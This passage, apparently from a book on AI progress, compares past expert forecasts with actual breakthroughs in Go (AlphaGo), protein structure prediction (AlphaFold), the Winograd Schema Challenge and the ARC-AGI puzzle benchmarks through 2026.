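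David Levy had a much better record, having correctly predicted that a chess program would beat the world champion in 1997 and that no Go program would win a match against a professional by 1994. He then told many people that a Go program would reach world-champion level in about 2035. In HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, he explained that strong Go players often can't say why a move is best. They talk of "better shape", which programmers cannot turn into rules. He reasoned that programmers could hardly make rapid progress if they couldn't get this knowledge from experts. Vision researchers had made the same assumption when they insisted that people must design the features by hand.

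Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, knew the state of the art as well as anyone. In May 2014, Wired reported his guess that a computer would take ten years to beat a human champion, and warned that even this might be optimistic (Oremus, 2016, *A Computer Has Beaten a Human Champion at Go. What Next?*). Two months later, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto wrote that progress had slowed over the past few years. They still expected programs to match the best humans "eventually" by adding a little Go knowledge to random search, but gave no date.

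Silver and colleagues cite the Wired article and two older works, from 2000 and 2002, for their claim that experts thought success was at least a decade away. A forecast of ten years or more made in 2002 would be consistent with success in 2015, so the evidence that experts still held this view just before AlphaGo comes mainly from Coulom.

Miles Brundage, who studied AI forecasting, collected several dissenting opinions in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), published the day before the match with Lee began. At an AI conference in 2015, Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, told him that superhuman Go was at most five years away. Another specialist, Alex Champandard, recalled a meeting at about that time of game-AI experts, who generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or someone similar could speed up progress. Brundage and others had also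 said publicly, well before DeepMind announced its win, that Coulom was too pessimistic.

Brundage published the conversation with Bowling only after AlphaGo had beaten Fan, and people remember good forecasts better than bad ones. But nobody had surveyed the field systematically, so the claim that experts expected another decade also relies on a few hand-picked opinions.

In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in computer Go's measured progress and predicted superhuman play in 2015. Brundage counts this as one year off. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates superhuman play to May 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, which would make the error two years. Either way, Yamashita's forecast was far closer than those of Hut, Levy or Coulom.

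He had a fairly steady trend to work with. Grace (2013) reports in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. A stone is one stone of head start, or roughly one amateur rank. Amateur ranks run from 30 kyu for a beginner to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to about 7 dan, with professionals above them. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) records that Zen, one of the best programs, rose from 1 dan in 2009 to 5 dan in 2012 on the KGS Go server, a website where people and programs play each other.

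Yamashita was also somewhat lucky. Progress on KGS then slowed, and Brundage thought that anyone who had repeated the calculation in early 2015 would probably have predicted a later date.

Another extrapolation went badly wrong. In *How long until a computer beats a pro*, a post to a mailing list for Go programmers, Hearn calculated that it would take 32 years if the Monte Carlo method did not improve. His intuition was ten years, and he thought better algorithms might shorten the 32 years by about a decade. Yamashita's trend already included the effect of better algorithms, because it measured how well the programs played.

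| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected wait | Wait until March 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hut | 1997 | 100 years, maybe more | 19 years |
| Levy | from about 1994 | about 40 years (until 2035) | 22 years |
| Yamashita | 2011 | 4 years | 5 years |
| Coulom | May 2014 | about 10 years | under 2 years |
| Bowling | 2015 | 5 years at most | about 1 year |

Hut and Coulom both expected a wait more than five times as long as the actual one. Coulom's error was proportionally no smaller than Hut's, even though he had seventeen more years of evidence and had written the best Go program in the world.

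The most useful evidence came in December 2014, seven months after Coulom's guess, when two groups published convolutional networks that chose Go moves without searching ahead. Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey's network beat GNU Go, an older program, in 86% of games, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. A larger network, from a group that included David Silver and AlexNet co-creator Ilya Sutskever, won 97% of its games against GNU Go and matched a tree-search program that simulated a million positions per move. MIT Technology Review ran a headline saying that neural networks looked set to thrash the best human players. This evidence was available when Bowling spoke to Brundage the following year.

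### How AlphaGo chooses a move

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two convolutional networks. The policy network proposes moves, and the value network judges who is winning.

The policy network takes the board as a picture of 19 by 19 points, with 48 numbers at each point instead of three colour values. These numbers record such things as the colour of the stone there and how many empty points its group touches. After 13 layers, the network gives a probability for every legal move. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from strong players' games on KGS, with the player's actual move as the right answer, much as AlexNet learned from labelled photographs. It correctly predicted 57.0% of the moves in games not used in training, compared with 44.4% for the best result from any other group.

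A copy of this network then played more than a million games against earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely, which is a simple form of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards instead of right answers). The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without any search, it won 85% of games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program.

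The value network has almost the same design but outputs a single number between −1 for a certain loss and 1 for a certain win. The first attempt to train it failed because of overfitting, which had also been a risk for AlexNet. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised the games. Its average squared error was 0.19 on training positions and 0.37 on new ones. The team then had the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself and used one position from each. The errors were now 0.226 and 0.234, so the value network's predictions were nearly as accurate on new positions as on training positions.

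To choose a move, AlphaGo runs many simulations. Each one starts at the current position and moves down the tree, at every step taking the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + 5\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average result of earlier simulations through move $a$, $P(a)$ is the policy network's probability for it, $N(a)$ is how many times the search has tried it, and $N$ is the total number of tries for all moves from that position.

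Suppose the search has run 100 simulations from a position. Move A has a probability of 40% from the policy network, 60 tries and an average result of 0.2, so it scores $0.2 + 5 \times 0.4 \times 10/61 \approx 0.53$. Move B has a probability of 10%, nine tries and an average of 0.1, so it scores $0.1 + 5 \times 0.1 \times 10/10 = 0.6$. The next simulation tries B, although A has done better so far, because B's average comes from only nine tries. The search almost never tries a move to which the policy network assigns a tiny $P(a)$.

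When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, AlphaGo judges it in two ways. The value network gives an estimate $v$, and a fast, crude program plays the game out to a result $z$. The search averages the two,

$$V = 0.5\,v + 0.5\,z$$

and uses the result to update $Q$ for every move on the path. When the time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

The search worked better with the policy network trained on human games than with the stronger copy. Silver and colleagues suggested this was because people consider a more varied set of good moves, while the stronger copy concentrates on one. Against Fan, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had in its 1997 chess match.

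### Measuring the jump in Elo points

An Elo rating expresses playing strength as a number, and the gap between two players' ratings gives the expected result. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has $R_B$, then A's expected share of the points is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

With a lead of 200 points, $E = 1/(1 + 10^{-0.5}) \approx 0.76$, so the stronger player wins about three games in four. As *truth from zero* (2017) notes, this holds for every game that uses the scale. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so DeepMind anchored its scale by giving Fan his published rating of 2,908.

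Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo on many combinations of hardware. The table gives some of the results, with Crazy Stone for comparison.

| Program | Processors | Graphics cards | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 32 | 0 | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo, as it played Fan | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| AlphaGo, largest version | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

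On one machine with eight graphics cards, AlphaGo was 961 points ahead of Crazy Stone. Silver and colleagues equate 230 points with one amateur rank, so the lead was about four ranks, or four years of progress at the old rate of a stone a year. The handicap games suggest a larger lead, because AlphaGo won 77% of them after giving Crazy Stone four stones. By this rough estimate, the jump was worth about as many years of earlier progress as AlexNet's.

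### Brundage's adjustment for hardware, data and effort

Brundage argued that much of the surprise came from comparing unlike things. Depending only on its hardware, the same program ranged from about 2,200 points, an amateur level, to over 3,000, a professional one. The smallest version was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no stronger than the newest experimental version of Zen. The largest used far more computing power than any earlier Go program on record. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, the programs at one event in November 2014 ran on laptops with only two processor cores.

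DeepMind also had more people. Individuals, pairs and university groups had written most Go programs, while 15 to 20 people worked on AlphaGo, some of them experts in computer Go. The team had a large collection of human games to train on. In Brundage's view, the old trend showed what small teams could do with small computers, so people should have expected faster progress once a rich company joined. He wrote that it "isn't obvious" whether AlphaGo was ahead of a suitably adjusted trend.

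The hardware part of the argument is weaker than it looks. Of the 987 rating points between the smallest and largest versions, 557 came from adding a second graphics card. The version with one card probably had too little computing power, because both networks had to share the card. A second card costs little, and AlphaGo with two cards was 809 points ahead of Crazy Stone, enough to win about 99 games in 100. Even the smallest version's "slight" lead of 252 points would win about four games in five. These comparisons are loose, because the hardware tests allowed two seconds a move and the tournament with other programs allowed five, but the difference in time favoured the other programs.

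Older programs could not have closed the gap just by using more hardware. Grace found in 2013 that doubling a Go program's computing power added about 100 Elo points, and less with each further doubling. Even at a constant 100 points per doubling, closing the 961-point gap would have taken nearly ten doublings, or about 800 times as much computing power. The single-machine version of AlphaGo almost certainly had a much smaller computing advantage than that.

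Silver and colleagues also removed parts of AlphaGo and tested what was left on a machine of the same type:

| Parts in use | Elo |
|---|---|
| Tree search with fast playouts, no networks | 1,457 |
| Policy network alone, no search | 1,517 |
| Search with both networks, no playouts | 2,177 |
| Search with policy network and playouts | 2,416 |
| Everything | 2,890 |

The networks added 1,433 points. This figure somewhat overstates their value, because AlphaGo's playouts used less hand-written Go knowledge than its rivals' did, and without networks it was weaker than Crazy Stone. The table also shows that Brundage was wrong to write that AlphaGo beat every existing program even without tree search. AlphaGo beat them all without playouts, but its policy network alone, without tree search, was well below Crazy Stone.

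Progress by other Go programs supports both sides. Brundage noted that a program by one or two people at Facebook had gained two or three ranks within a few months, reaching 5 dan. He also noted that the experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016. So AlphaGo's lead over the newest programs was smaller than its lead in DeepMind's tournament. But both programs used neural networks, so small teams were also finding that networks worked.

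Outside experts mostly saw a real advance. Yoshua Bengio, a leading neural-network researcher, thought the main novelty was how DeepMind had combined known techniques, and Jonathan Schaeffer called the result "a huge leap forward", according to Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*. Brundage only wanted people to be slightly less surprised. The tests suggest that the networks provided most of the gain in strength, while DeepMind's money and staff largely explain why it came in 2015 rather than some years later.

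Brundage's point about effort is the most useful for judging the forecasts. Coulom's estimate of ten years might have been good if hobbyists and university groups had remained the only ones working on computer Go. Levy admitted that he had not allowed for Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, taking on Go. The experts at Champandard's meeting avoided this mistake by saying what a large company could do if it tried.

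### The match with Lee Sedol

Experts also underestimated AlphaGo after its first victory. David Fotland, who had written Go programs for decades, called the leap "completely unexpected and unprecedented" in January 2016. He and Schaeffer still predicted that Lee would win in March. AlphaGo won 4–1, according to a timeline from the University of Alberta.

Their prediction would have been sensible if AlphaGo had stayed the same. Brundage put Lee's rating at around 3,500, and a player with that rating should win nearly nine in ten games against the October version, which was rated 3,140. But DeepMind had five months to improve the program between the matches. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports a rating of 3,739 for the version that played Lee. That version would have beaten the October one about 97% of the time.

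Brundage made a better forecast by extending the graph of playing strength against hardware. He found that more computing power and longer thinking time might be enough to reach Lee's level. He also expected the program itself to improve, and he gave AlphaGo "a very good chance" against Lee.

### What AlphaGo Zero added

Brundage had written that nobody would know how much AlphaGo depended on human games until DeepMind trained a version without them. DeepMind did so in October 2017. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe a program that began with random moves and learned only by playing itself. They made several other changes:

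- The network's input contained only the black and white stones, without the extra features that people had designed.
- One network did both jobs, proposing moves and predicting the winner.
- The search relied on the network's judgement and no longer played games out to the end.

The network played better with search than alone, so it trained on games played with search, learning to imitate the moves and predict the results. The improved network then made the search stronger for the next round of training. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. After 40 days, its rating was 5,185.

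Human games had therefore been a convenient but unnecessary starting point. The result also undermined Levy's reason for choosing 2035, because AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go without anyone extracting knowledge from expert players. Satinder Singh, a computer scientist who wrote a commentary on the paper, concluded that such programs can do much better than ones that rely on human expertise, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017).

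AlphaGo Zero also weakened the argument that hardware explained the gains. It played on four TPUs, chips that Google designed for neural networks, while the version that beat Lee had used 48. Silver and Hassabis credited the falling power use to better chips as well as better algorithms, but a program that played better on so much less equipment must owe a lot to its design. Training, however, took millions of games of self-play, each with a search at every move, which small teams could not easily have afforded.

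Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, had raised a different objection in 2016. She pointed out that AlphaGo needed millions of examples where people seem to need a few, and that it could not transfer what it had learned even to a similar game with different rules. Both criticisms still applied to AlphaGo Zero, which needed no human examples but trained on an enormous number that it generated itself, and still played only Go.

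The New York Times writer who interviewed Hut predicted in 1997 that a computer victory at Go would be a sign of AI becoming "as good as the real thing", but by 2016 he no longer thought so. He was right that a good program would need to recognise subtle patterns, but wrong to assume that a program able to do this on a Go board would have anything like general human intelligence.

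## Protein structures, pronoun puzzles and grid puzzles

After Go, DeepMind turned to predicting the shapes of proteins, a problem biologists had worked on for about fifty years. Scores stayed low for a long time and then rose fast. The same happened on two tests of a different sort, the Winograd Schema Challenge and ARC-AGI. Their designers chose pronoun puzzles and coloured grids mainly because solving them seemed to require common sense or the ability to learn something new.

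### Protein structure and the CASP contests

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from a gene, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. In principle the order should be enough to work out the shape, but the number of possible shapes makes this difficult. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take only three positions, the chain would have $3^{100} \approx 5 \times 10^{47}$ possible shapes.

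Since 1994, John Moult and other biologists have run a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) every two years. They collect proteins whose shapes experimenters have worked out, or soon will, but have not yet published, so the competing teams cannot look up the answers. One target in 2020 was ORF8, a small protein from the virus that causes Covid-19. The teams received its sequence of amino acids and had to predict the position of each one in space.

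The main score, the global distance test or GDT, comes from laying the prediction over the experimental shape as closely as possible:

$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

Here $P_d$ is the percentage of amino acids that lie within $d$ ångströms of the right place. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring atoms in a protein are one or two ångströms apart. A prediction with 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its amino acids inside the four limits scores 70. Moult regards a score of about 90 as comparable with experimental results. Near misses earn partial credit, so the score should rise gradually as predictions improve. An all-or-nothing scoring rule therefore cannot explain the jump that followed.

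The hardest targets are proteins unlike any whose shape is already known. The best teams never scored much above 40 on these in the decade up to 2016.

| Contest | Best team on the hardest targets | Median GDT |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | university groups | about 40 |
| 2018 | AlphaFold (DeepMind) | 58.9 |
| 2020 | AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind) | 87.0 |

AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 across all the 2020 targets, easy and hard. No other team came close in 2020, whereas in 2018 the next two teams scored about 52.5, so university groups had also achieved roughly two-thirds of the 2018 rise.

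The gains came from comparing related sequences. Many species have slightly different versions of the same protein. If two amino acids touch in the folded shape, a mutation in one often makes the fit worse until a matching mutation occurs in the other. Pairs of positions that tend to change together are therefore probably close in space, even if they are far apart along the chain. Biologists had used this idea for years, but it worked poorly until they had enough sequences and better statistics. On hard targets, the share of the best program's predicted contacts that were real rose from 27% in 2014 to 47% in 2016 and 70% in 2018. This rise was an early sign of progress while the main score still looked stuck.

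The first AlphaFold used a convolutional network to estimate the distance between every pair of amino acids, then adjusted a model of the chain until it fitted those distances. AlphaFold 2, which John Jumper and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2021, does the whole job with one trained system:

1. It searches databases for related sequences and lines them up in a table, with one sequence per row.
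2. A network passes information back and forth between this table and a second one, which has an entry for every pair of amino acids. The second table helps to keep the geometry consistent. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A and C cannot be far apart.
3. The last part of the network places each amino acid in space as a separate rigid piece and moves the pieces into position.
4. The system feeds its result back in and repeats the process several times.

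DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had deposited in a public archive since the 1970s. The archive supplied training examples, roughly as ImageNet had for photographs. AlphaFold 2 also relies on the sequences of related proteins, and Jumper and colleagues reported that its accuracy fell substantially when a protein had fewer than about 30 of them. Biologists had long hoped to calculate a protein's shape from the physics of its chain alone, a problem that AlphaFold 2 mostly bypassed.

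Experts' earlier expectations are harder to establish here than for Go. When DeepMind announced the result, the Nobel laureate Venki Ramakrishnan said it came decades before many people in the field would have predicted. Janet Thornton, a leading structural biologist, said she had begun to think that nobody would solve the problem in her lifetime. Both were praising the winner after the event, and neither cited a dated forecast. Anyone who had seen the 2018 scores should have been less surprised. Another gain of 19 points would have taken the score on the hardest targets to about 78 in 2020, nine points below the actual result.

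Moult told *Nature* that the problem was solved "in some sense". Stephen Curry, a structural biologist at Imperial College London, objected within days to headlines that dropped the qualification. AlphaFold 2 predicted the final shape of a single chain but not how the chain folds into it, and Curry doubted that its predictions were precise enough for designing drugs. Other biologists pointed to proteins that work in groups, switch between shapes or have no fixed shape at all. Later programs, including AlphaFold 3 in 2024, made considerable progress on groups of molecules. Still, the 2020 result gave biologists who wanted the shape of an ordinary single protein very nearly what they had been asking for.

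### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The next test looked much easier for people. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) tell its history, and several of them had helped to create it. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed it around 2010 as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. One of his examples became famous:

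- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

In the first sentence "it" is the trophy, and in the second it is the suitcase. A program sees one sentence of the pair, picked at random, and chooses between the two nouns. Since the sentences differ by a single word, any shortcut that ignores that word, such as always choosing the noun nearest the pronoun, is right exactly half the time. The designers also tried to exclude pairs solvable from word associations. They rejected a sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because it was "going so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. People get around 95% right, usually without noticing that the pronoun was ambiguous.

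Levesque and his colleagues thought pronoun puzzles would be hard for machines because a program would need to know, among much else, how objects fit into containers and why people resent ingratitude, and to reason with this knowledge. The puzzles were also harder to write than they expected. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour, and the standard collection never reached 300 sentences.

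Some people disagreed at the start. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, warned Davis by email that the challenge would attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved the puzzles without solving the problem of understanding. Two months later Ed Hovy, a language researcher, said a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it. Neither gave a date, but both were right about the method. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built one of the first systems to do much better than chance.

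The challenge ran as a contest only once, at an AI conference in 2016. Six programs attempted 60 pronoun questions taken from books and newspapers, a kind that is easier to collect. The best program answered 58% correctly. Most of the other programs contained hand-written knowledge that fitted the published examples, and they did no better than guessing on new ones.

| Date | Best reported score | Questions |
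|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 58% | the contest's 60 |
| 2018 | 57.1% | the original collection |
| May 2019 | 72.5% | the original collection |
| June 2019 | 89.0% | a related set with unpublished test sentences |
| November 2019 | 90.1% | the original collection |

The 2018 figure comes from *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), which describes it as the first result better than chance on the original sentences. It was not much better than chance. Other researchers found in 2018 that simple word associations, such as people repairing roofs more often than trees, would settle 37 of 273 sentences in the collection. A program that used only these associations and guessed the rest would get about 57%.

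Associations of that sort cannot explain a score of 90%. The later gains came from language models already trained on enormous amounts of text, so nobody had to write down facts about suitcases. A simple way to use such a model is to replace the pronoun with each candidate in turn and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the resulting sentences. RoBERTa, one of these models, reached 90.1% after further training on puzzles of the same type. Crowd workers had written about 44,000 of these puzzles, many of which broke Levesque's rules.

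#### The panel's two-year forecast

Shortly before machines beat the Winograd schema challenge, one expert predicted that they would not do so within two years. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), who writes about the risks of AI, describes a conference panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that machines with general human ability were very far off. From the audience, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do in the next two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other named Winograd schemas, and felt "quite confident" that scores would not reach 80 or 90% in that time, whatever techniques people used.

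The forecast seems to have come true, although people sometimes describe it as a failed prediction. When Yudkowsky published his essay in October 2017, he reckoned that the forecast had about a year left to run, which puts the deadline around the end of 2018. The best score on the original sentences was still 72.5% in May 2019. It reached 89% that June, about six months after the deadline.

Yudkowsky also mentioned a "big breakthrough" within months of the panel, and cited a paper with scores of up to 70%. That paper probably used different questions, since the published histories record no score that high on the original ones at that time. He granted that the forecaster's margin for error had been enough so far. His memory is the only source for the anecdote, and his main point was how hesitant the panel became when he asked for something specific. Still, the expert has a better record than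 most of the Go forecasters, having chosen a short deadline and a measurable threshold, and left room above the existing score of 50 to 60%.

#### What the 90% measured

Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the challenge had been a poor test of common sense. They cited a 2021 study in which Yanai Elazar and others found that the apparent progress came partly from lenient scoring, clues left in the sentences and answers that had leaked into the training data. When Elazar's group corrected for these, the models of the day scored significantly lower.

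Part of the trouble was that almost none of the puzzles involved reasoning about what one person knows of another's beliefs, and none dealt with how to share out scarce goods. In 2013 other researchers urged the designers to make programs explain their answers as a safeguard, but the designers left this out because nobody knew how to mark the explanations. Later tests did ask for explanations, and models that chose the right noun often could not pick the right reason.

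The deeper mistake was to assume that machines would have to do the task the way people do it. Many vision researchers had made the same mistake before 2012, and so had David Levy about Go. In this case, though, the method was the whole reason for setting the task, so when programs solved it another way, the designers could no longer treat success as evidence of common sense.

The same paper lists AI's remaining failures, including nonsensical answers and speech transcription full of errors. That list dates from the first months of ChatGPT and is no guide to what models can do now, but the criticism of the test doesn't depend on it.

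### Chollet's grid puzzles

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, built ARC-AGI in 2019 to block the kind of shortcut that had just defeated the Winograd challenge. The test consists of small puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a grid before and after some change, then a new grid to which the solver must apply the same change. In one puzzle, green lines run across a black background, and in each example the areas they completely enclose turn yellow. The solver has to work out this rule and fill in the right squares of the new grid. An answer counts only if every square is correct.

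The puzzles need no knowledge beyond simple ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. Each has its own rule, and the organisers keep some puzzles secret, so a system that only recalls patterns from its training should do badly. Language models did badly for years, even as they grew enormously. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, GPT-4 scored close to 0%, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024.

On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize, which runs contests based on Chollet's test, announced in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that OpenAI's new o3 model had scored 75.7% on 100 non-public puzzles, and 87.5% with far more computing. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) say the leap from 5% to 87.5% surprised the many people who had expected meaningful progress to take years, but they offer no evidence of who those people were.

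The comparison with 5% also exaggerates the jump, because GPT-4o had never held the record. Chollet himself noted that programs which simply try out combinations of basic operations had reached up to 50% years earlier. During the 2024 contest, the best entry rose from 33% to 55.5%, according to ARC Prize (2024), and combining many of the contest entries gave 81%. The method of counting years of earlier progress gives very different answers for the two trends:

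- Language models had gained 5 points in four years, or 1.25 a year. On that trend, a score of 75.7% was about 56 years early.
- The contest record had gained 22.5 points in about six months. On that trend, the 20 points from 55.5% to 75.7% were worth about five months.

The second calculation is rough, because the contest used a different set of secret puzzles and allowed much less computing. Still, it suggests that machines were becoming able to solve ARC-AGI by late 2024. The sudden change was that a general language model could solve the puzzles.

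### Reasoning at answer time

A typical language model in 2023 started answering immediately and did a fixed amount of computing for each token, so it had little room to try a rule, find that it failed on the second example and look for another. OpenAI trained its o-series models to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. The first, o1, did much better than GPT-4o on the grid puzzles, and o3 did better still.

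The test of o3 used two settings, whose prices ARC Prize later revised.

| | Lower computing | Higher computing |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

Each attempt ran to about 56,000 tokens in both settings, about the length of a short novel. The expensive setting made about 170 times as many attempts and gained 11.8 points, or about 1.6 points for every doubling of the cost. Most of the improvement over GPT-4o therefore came from the reasoning within an attempt, and only a little from repetition.

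Repeated attempts help because a correct rule is much easier to check than to find. If each attempt has a 10% chance of finding the right rule, the chance that at least one of six independent attempts finds it is $1 - 0.9^6 \approx 47\%$. A system that can recognise the right rule gets nearly all of that benefit. It can test each rule on the puzzle's examples, since a wrong rule usually fails to reproduce at least one of them.

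Chollet compared o3 to a program that searches through possible chains of reasoning, much as AlphaGo searches through moves. He admitted that this was speculation, and it suited him, because he had long recommended this kind of guided search. He had better evidence for his claim that nobody could have reached these scores by making GPT-4 larger, since four years of bigger models had raised scores by 5 points.

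The price made o3 impractical for such work, since people solved the puzzles for about $5 each. OpenAI had also trained the tested version on most of the public practice puzzles, and ARC Prize had no chance to measure how much that helped. Even at the higher setting, o3 failed about 9% of the public puzzles, including some that people find easy.

Later work showed that even a small network could do fairly well. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, describes a network with only 7 million adjustable numbers that scored 45% on the first version by repeatedly refining its answer. It is about a ninth of the size of AlexNet and was built for puzzles like these. So a system can score high on ARC-AGI without anything like general intelligence, although o3 was less specialized and could also write essays and software.

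### The second and third versions

ARC-AGI-2 came out in early 2025 with harder puzzles in the same format, many of which combine several rules. Chollet had predicted that o3 might get less than 30% on it even with heavy computing, while a smart person with no training would get over 95%. The winner of the 2025 contest scored 24.03%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won in December 2026 with 91.25%, less than two years after the puzzles came out, and that three other teams also passed 85%, the organisers' target for their main prize.

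These entries had to run offline on modest hardware, so they could not use the largest commercial models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that reached 87.22% on the public leaderboard with a freely available Chinese language model and four graphics cards. Several copies of the model write small programs that apply a suspected rule and run them on the examples, and a further step inspects and revises the results. Running the programs provides the direct check that Chollet had found missing in o3, which reasoned in words. Frieder credits the score to many small choices in design and training. AlexNet's lead was also built up from modest additions.

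The third version, released in March 2026, consists of simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions a system needs on each level with a human baseline. To set the baseline, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. A system scores 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than the baseline.

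*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, explains that the format changed because even carefully built sets of fixed puzzles become open to overfitting once developers produce training data aimed at them. The paper also called the new test the only general one of its kind that AI systems had not yet mastered, which was true for about six months.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Developer's setup |
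|---|---|---|---|
| March | best at launch | 0.51% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The May score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The March and July scores come from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* by Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026). The September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December results come from Faisal.

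The two columns differ in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The developer's setup keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses the record when it grows too long. OpenAI had pointed out the problem in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company said it was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at simple games when it had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. Keeping the reasoning and compressing the record tripled the model's score.

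Zeng and colleagues went further the same month. They had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against everything that had happened so far and use it to plan their moves. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% with this method and 13.33% in the standard setup, with the same weights in both cases. Much of the low score in July therefore reflected how people were running the model, and the score badly understated what the model could do.

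Reasoning at answer time also mattered less here than it had for o3, provided the model could remember. In the developer's setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with extra reasoning switched off and between 98% and 99.9% with it on. In the standard setup, raising the reasoning effort from low to maximum increased the score from 17.5% to 62.7% and cut the cost of the whole test from about $38,000 to $26,000.

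The column for the standard setup is better for comparing companies, and ARC Prize argues that a truly general system should cope with that setup. The column for the developer's setup is the natural choice for judging whether machines can do the task at all, because that setup lets them keep their memories, as people playing the games did.

### How the designers responded

ARC Prize's team openly reported that it had misjudged the third version. The team had expected machines to need far more actions than people, even on games the machines finished. But ARC Prize found that Astra, in the developer's setup at maximum effort, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The organisers now think that a leading model either fails to understand a game or, once it understands it, plays about as efficiently as people do.

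Chollet had called o3 a genuine breakthrough and written that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating. He also repeated what he had said before the result, that passing the test would not amount to general intelligence. ARC Prize said the same about Astra, noting that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. It plans to release a fourth version of the test in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

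Chollet keeps replacing his test with new versions, but he has said when he would stop. He will accept that general intelligence has arrived when it becomes impossible to invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that standard AI is clearly getting closer. The first version went unbeaten for about five years, the second for less than two and the third for about six months.

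The Winograd designers took the defeat of their test harder, calling it "sobering". They had believed that a program would need common sense to pass, so when RoBERTa passed, they had to either credit it with common sense or abandon the test. Kocijan and colleagues abandoned it, and came to doubt that any large set of short, similar questions could measure common sense. They suggested longer tasks with freer answers, or interactive questioning, though such tests are harder to mark.

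Moult and the other CASP organisers had less to explain, because they had directly measured what they cared about. Biologists can use a correct protein shape however a program arrived at it, and the lack of a theory of folding didn't make AlphaFold 2's answers less accurate. The organisers kept the contest going, and in 2022 they dropped some older categories and added categories for the binding of drug-like molecules to proteins and for RNA, a related kind of molecule. On RNA that year, older methods guided by human experts did better than deep learning.

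## Mathematics from school problems to open conjectures

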